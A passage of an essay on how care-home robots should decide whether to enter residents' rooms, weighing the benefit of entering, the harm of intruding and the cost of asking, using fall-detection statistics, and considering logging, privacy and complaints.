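Asking always carries a penalty c, but the robot then goes in only if it is welcome. Asking is therefore better than acting when (1 − p)H > c, and better than staying out when pB > c.

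If B = 1, H = 10 and c = 0.1, the robot acts without asking only when p is above 0.99, asks when p is between 0.1 and 0.99, and otherwise stays out. These numbers are invented, and a real resident's could be very different. A robot that couldn't ask would act whenever p was above about 0.91 (10/11) and otherwise stay out. Being able to ask makes the robot more careful when p is between 0.91 and 0.99, because it checks before acting. It also makes the robot more useful when p is between 0.1 and 0.91, because it asks instead of staying out.

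The robot with the glass of water has found the door ajar and can't tell whether a wash is under way, so it can't go in yet. An engineer would also like it to keep its images of a near-collision with a wheelchair. The home has banned recording in bedrooms, but suppose it hadn't.

| | Entering | Keeping the images |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is acceptable (p) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Benefit (B) | 1 | 0.5 |
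| Harm if unwelcome (H) | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of asking (c) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of acting | −4.5 | −19.0 |
| Value of asking | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Value of doing neither | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask to enter but not mention the images, because explaining what would happen to them takes longer than asking to come in, and the two residents are unlikely to agree. A single privacy-risk score for the room would not have shown this difference.

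### Where does p come from?

The calculation is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of p. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that a robot's confidence score may not be calibrated, so things it scores at 90% may not be true 90% of the time. The paper also points out that one score can combine different kinds of doubt. A robot that doesn't know whether it heard "yes" should ask again, while one that doesn't know whether the curtain is closed should check a sensor on the rail.

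Vision-language models are often overconfident, according to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026). Their system corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test cases with known answers to work out how far to trust a model. The builder chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and the robot keeps every option it can't rule out at that rate. If one action is left, the robot takes it. If several are left, it asks the person which they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a human to step in. Yuan and colleagues tested the system on tasks such as fitting a block into the right hole, and report a 30% improvement over uncorrected methods in ambiguous situations.

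Such a guarantee holds only if the test cases resemble the situations the robot will meet, and only on average. In a care home, a robot that is right at 95% of doors could still be wrong every morning at the door of one resident with unusual wishes.

Without such measures, many models don't hold back enough. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out, such as handing over someone's favourite drink without knowing which drink that is. The best model held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, on 16.5%. Better prompts raised the Google model's score to 93.6%. But every instruction called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned when to ask.

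### When asking goes wrong

People's answers can be wrong too. Suppose that when a visit is unwelcome, the robot still comes away with a "yes" in a fraction e of cases, because it misheard or because the resident agrees to everything. The value of asking falls to:

pB − (1 − p)eH − c

With e = 0.1 and the earlier numbers for entry, asking is worthwhile only when p is above 0.55, up from 0.1. The robot with the water, at p = 0.5, should now stay out and find someone to take the glass in. The upper cut-off hardly moves, so unreliable answers are a reason to stay out more often, but never to enter without asking. Such answers are probably most common among residents who are confused or anxious to please, so a member of staff should go in with the robot when it visits them.

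Asking can also be an intrusion, since it may wake someone or interrupt a wash. If this raises c to 0.5, the robot asks only when p is above 0.5, which is sensible, but it also starts acting without asking at 0.95 instead of 0.99. The more a question would disturb someone, the more readily the robot enters without asking. The builder has to prevent this by making the robot wait whenever it is a bad time to ask.

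Research on robots that ask for help also supports asking selectively. In *PACT*'s (2026) experiments, methods that asked more often were not necessarily more accurate, and methods that learned when to ask tended to do better. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) warns that badly timed interventions add to a remote operator's workload without improving the robot's performance.

Some of this research doesn't apply to entering bedrooms. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how willing a person is to help it. After two refusals in a row, its estimate fell to 5%. It then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. Explaining is reasonable when two partners share a chore, but a robot that has been refused entry to a bedroom shouldn't try to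 change the person's mind.

### Can a benefit outweigh someone's dignity?

The model also treats dignity as one more quantity to weigh. In the shared room, the formula subtracts the roommate's harm from the thirsty resident's benefit as if both belonged to the same woman. As in Zhang and colleagues' formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any intrusion if the robot can't ask.

For those who think dignity should never be traded for other benefits, prohibiting the acts that no ordinary errand can justify, such as walking in on someone washing to deliver a drink, works better than setting H to infinity. With an infinite H, even a tiny chance of a mistaken "yes" would keep the robot out of every bedroom, including those of residents who like having it there. The robot can still use the calculation for smaller matters, such as whether to disturb someone who is reading. People will disagree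 about which acts to prohibit, and they can't use the model to decide.

### When does a suspected fall justify going in?

A person on the floor may need help badly and be unable to ask for it. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 for a year and recorded 265 falls, 82% of which happened when the person was alone. In sheltered housing, 27% of falls left someone on the floor for an hour or more. In care homes and hospitals, everyone who fell needed help to get up, but 8% of falls left someone on the floor that long.

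A robot has a stronger case for entering when the person lives alone. In a care home, the most useful thing it can do is call staff, because it probably can't lift anyone. *Fall incidents unraveled*, a study of 26 real falls on video, found that staff took eight minutes on average to respond to a call alarm. The robot has to call first, but while waiting at the bedside it could talk to the person or let a nurse speak to them. In the safety scenes in *LUDIUS*, the models' most common failure was to tackle an emergency the robot couldn't handle without fetching a responsible adult.

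Most suspected falls, however, are false alarms. *Multifactorial falls prevention programme compared with usual care in UK care homes* (Logan, Horne and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 84 homes, with about 10 falls per 1,000 resident-days under usual care. At that rate, a home with 50 residents would have about 50 falls in 100 days. Suppose a detector catches 45 of them. The table shows how many of its alarms would be real.

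| False alarms per resident | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real falls |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| One every 10 days | 500 | 8% |
| One every 100 days | 50 | 47% |

The top row is realistic for older detectors. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports a test with nine care-home residents over 214 hours. The system caught the only fall and raised 10 false alarms, slightly more than one per day of monitoring. A detector can have a high accuracy figure and still raise frequent false alarms. The one in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* correctly dismissed 95.5% of the events that weren't falls (its specificity), but still raised more than five false alarms an hour. Staff can't keep responding at that rate, as the South Australian pilot showed.

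Newer systems raise fewer false alarms but can miss falls. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a prototype from their company, Senecta, that sends short thermal videos from an occupied room to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, while two conventional detectors raised 14.2 and 23.9 a day. But it detected only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. When the researchers removed one cautious sentence from its instructions, it detected all nine and still raised no false alarms in ordinary life. However, it also mistook people who lay down on purpose for people who had fallen.

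Seventy-six hours is also a short test for an event that happens once in 100 days. Junca and Junca calculate that the true rate could be as high as 1.2 false alarms a day, no better than the table's top row. *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026) reported a similar result on a benchmark of about 30 sequences, where its system raised no false alarms but missed about one fall in four.

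### What silence after a knock shows

An alarm is therefore a reason to check on the resident rather than go straight in. The robot can knock and ask whether she is all right, but she may not answer. In the middle row of the table, 8% of alarms are real. If half of the people who have fallen can't reply, and a resident who hasn't fallen leaves only 5% of daytime knocks unanswered, silence raises the chance of a fall from 8% to 47%. At night she might sleep through 60% of knocks, and silence would leave the chance at about 7%.

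A robot can learn a lot from the silence of someone who nearly always answers, but almost nothing from the silence of someone who is probably asleep. It should not treat silence as permission in either case.

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built a check of this kind into a robot dog for older people. When the robot detects a possible fall, it stops, asks "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds before raising the alarm. The wait drops to 40 seconds if it also detects closed eyes, and to 20 if it detects that the person is lying down. The person can cancel the alarm or call for help at once, by voice or with a button. Saying "stop" halts the robot's movement but leaves any emergency alert running, so that someone frightened of the robot doesn't accidentally cancel help.

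The design is sensible, but five seconds of closed eyes alone are enough to start the countdown. Anyone who dozed off in front of the robot would get the question, and sleeping through it would set off an alarm. Meng and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and tested the system in 105 automated trials and 25 staged trials in which the same researcher always played the older person.

In a care home, a reasonable rule would let the robot enter without an answer only on strong evidence that someone needs help, such as a crash followed by a cry, or an alarm followed by silence from someone who normally replies. Before entering, it should have called staff and have something useful to do until they arrive. It should announce itself as it goes in, keep no images, and leave when a member of staff tells it to. If the evidence is weaker, it should wait at the door for a person to decide. *Navigating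 human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that a robot defer to a human when its confidence is low, and gives fall detection as an example. Some residents will say in advance that they don't want the robot to enter even in an emergency, and the home should send a person instead.

### Doing less instead of nothing

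A robot has several options between going in and going away. Horvitz recommends that a program do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. A robot can likewise match its response to what it is unsure about.

| What the robot is unsure about | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Whether this is a good moment | Wait, or come back in ten minutes |
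| Whether anyone knows it is there | Announce itself from the corridor |
| Whether it might see something private | Turn the camera away, or switch to coarse images |
| Whether the resident wants a robot near her | Give the glass to a care worker |
| Whether someone is unwell | Call a carer and stay by the door |

The robot should switch its camera to low-resolution images at the doorway, well before it reaches the bed. When Huang and colleagues asked whether an image contained anything private at all, people wanted a lower resolution while the robot was still at a middle distance. They became stricter only close up when the question was whether they could recognise the private thing.

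*LUDIUS* allows a robot one attempt at an ambiguous instruction if a mistake would be easy to undo, such as bringing the wrong box, but requires it to ask before it touches anything private. A robot should also ask before it enters a room, because backing out doesn't undo the fright it may have given someone or what a remote operator may have seen.

A robot bringing water should limit how long it waits for a reply, because a long wait leaves the resident thirsty. LookOut waited longer when it thought the user probably wanted its help, and longer still if it heard a "hmmm". If no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A care robot could give extra time to a resident who has asked for the water or is searching for a word. If it still can't deliver the water, it should tell a nurse before it leaves.

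### Logs that don't become surveillance

Residents can contest a robot's decision only if there is a record of it. The robot dog logs the signs it detects, the risk level, the commands it receives and what it does, each with a time. The log contains no video or sound, but it is enough to reconstruct a mistake. If a care home kept months of entries about lying down and closed eyes, the log would also become a record of when someone slept.

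A care home needs less. For the errand with the water, the log could read:

```
10:04  room 12  entry      not made   a prohibition applied
10:05  nurse    message    sent       delay
10:16  room 12  entry      made       invited by voice
```

The first line leaves out which prohibition applied, to keep the roommate's routine private. The robot could keep the specific reason separately for a few days, open only to whoever investigates a complaint. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend access by role, so that carers see only what they need, and ways for people to review and delete what a system has captured. But if someone has complained about a visit, the home should keep the relevant entries until it has dealt with the complaint, even if another person in the room wants them deleted.

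Managers and inspectors can mostly work with totals, such as how often the robot entered without an answer and how many of those entries were false alarms. They don't need to know how long a particular care worker spent behind the curtain. A member of staff should review each emergency entry within a day and tell the resident what happened, since she may have slept through it.

### Who hears an appeal?

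Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that in a shared home, somebody has to decide the rules and settle disagreements about them. Anyone in the room should be able to send the robot away immediately without giving a reason. To handle later complaints, the home should name someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer and, if possible, didn't choose the robot. Until that person decides, the robot should follow the more restrictive option. If the complaint succeeds, the home should correct the cause. Rewriting a rule or amending a recorded permission is fairly easy, but removing a learned norm may mean switching off that part of the robot's learning until engineers retrain it.

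Residents should also be able to complain that the robot stayed out. If a home receives complaints only about intrusions, it will keep adding restrictions without hearing from residents like the woman who waited forty minutes for her water. Some residents can't complain because they have forgotten the visit or can't describe it. An independent advocate could review a sample of the robot's visits to them each month and, with their agreement, watch a few in person.
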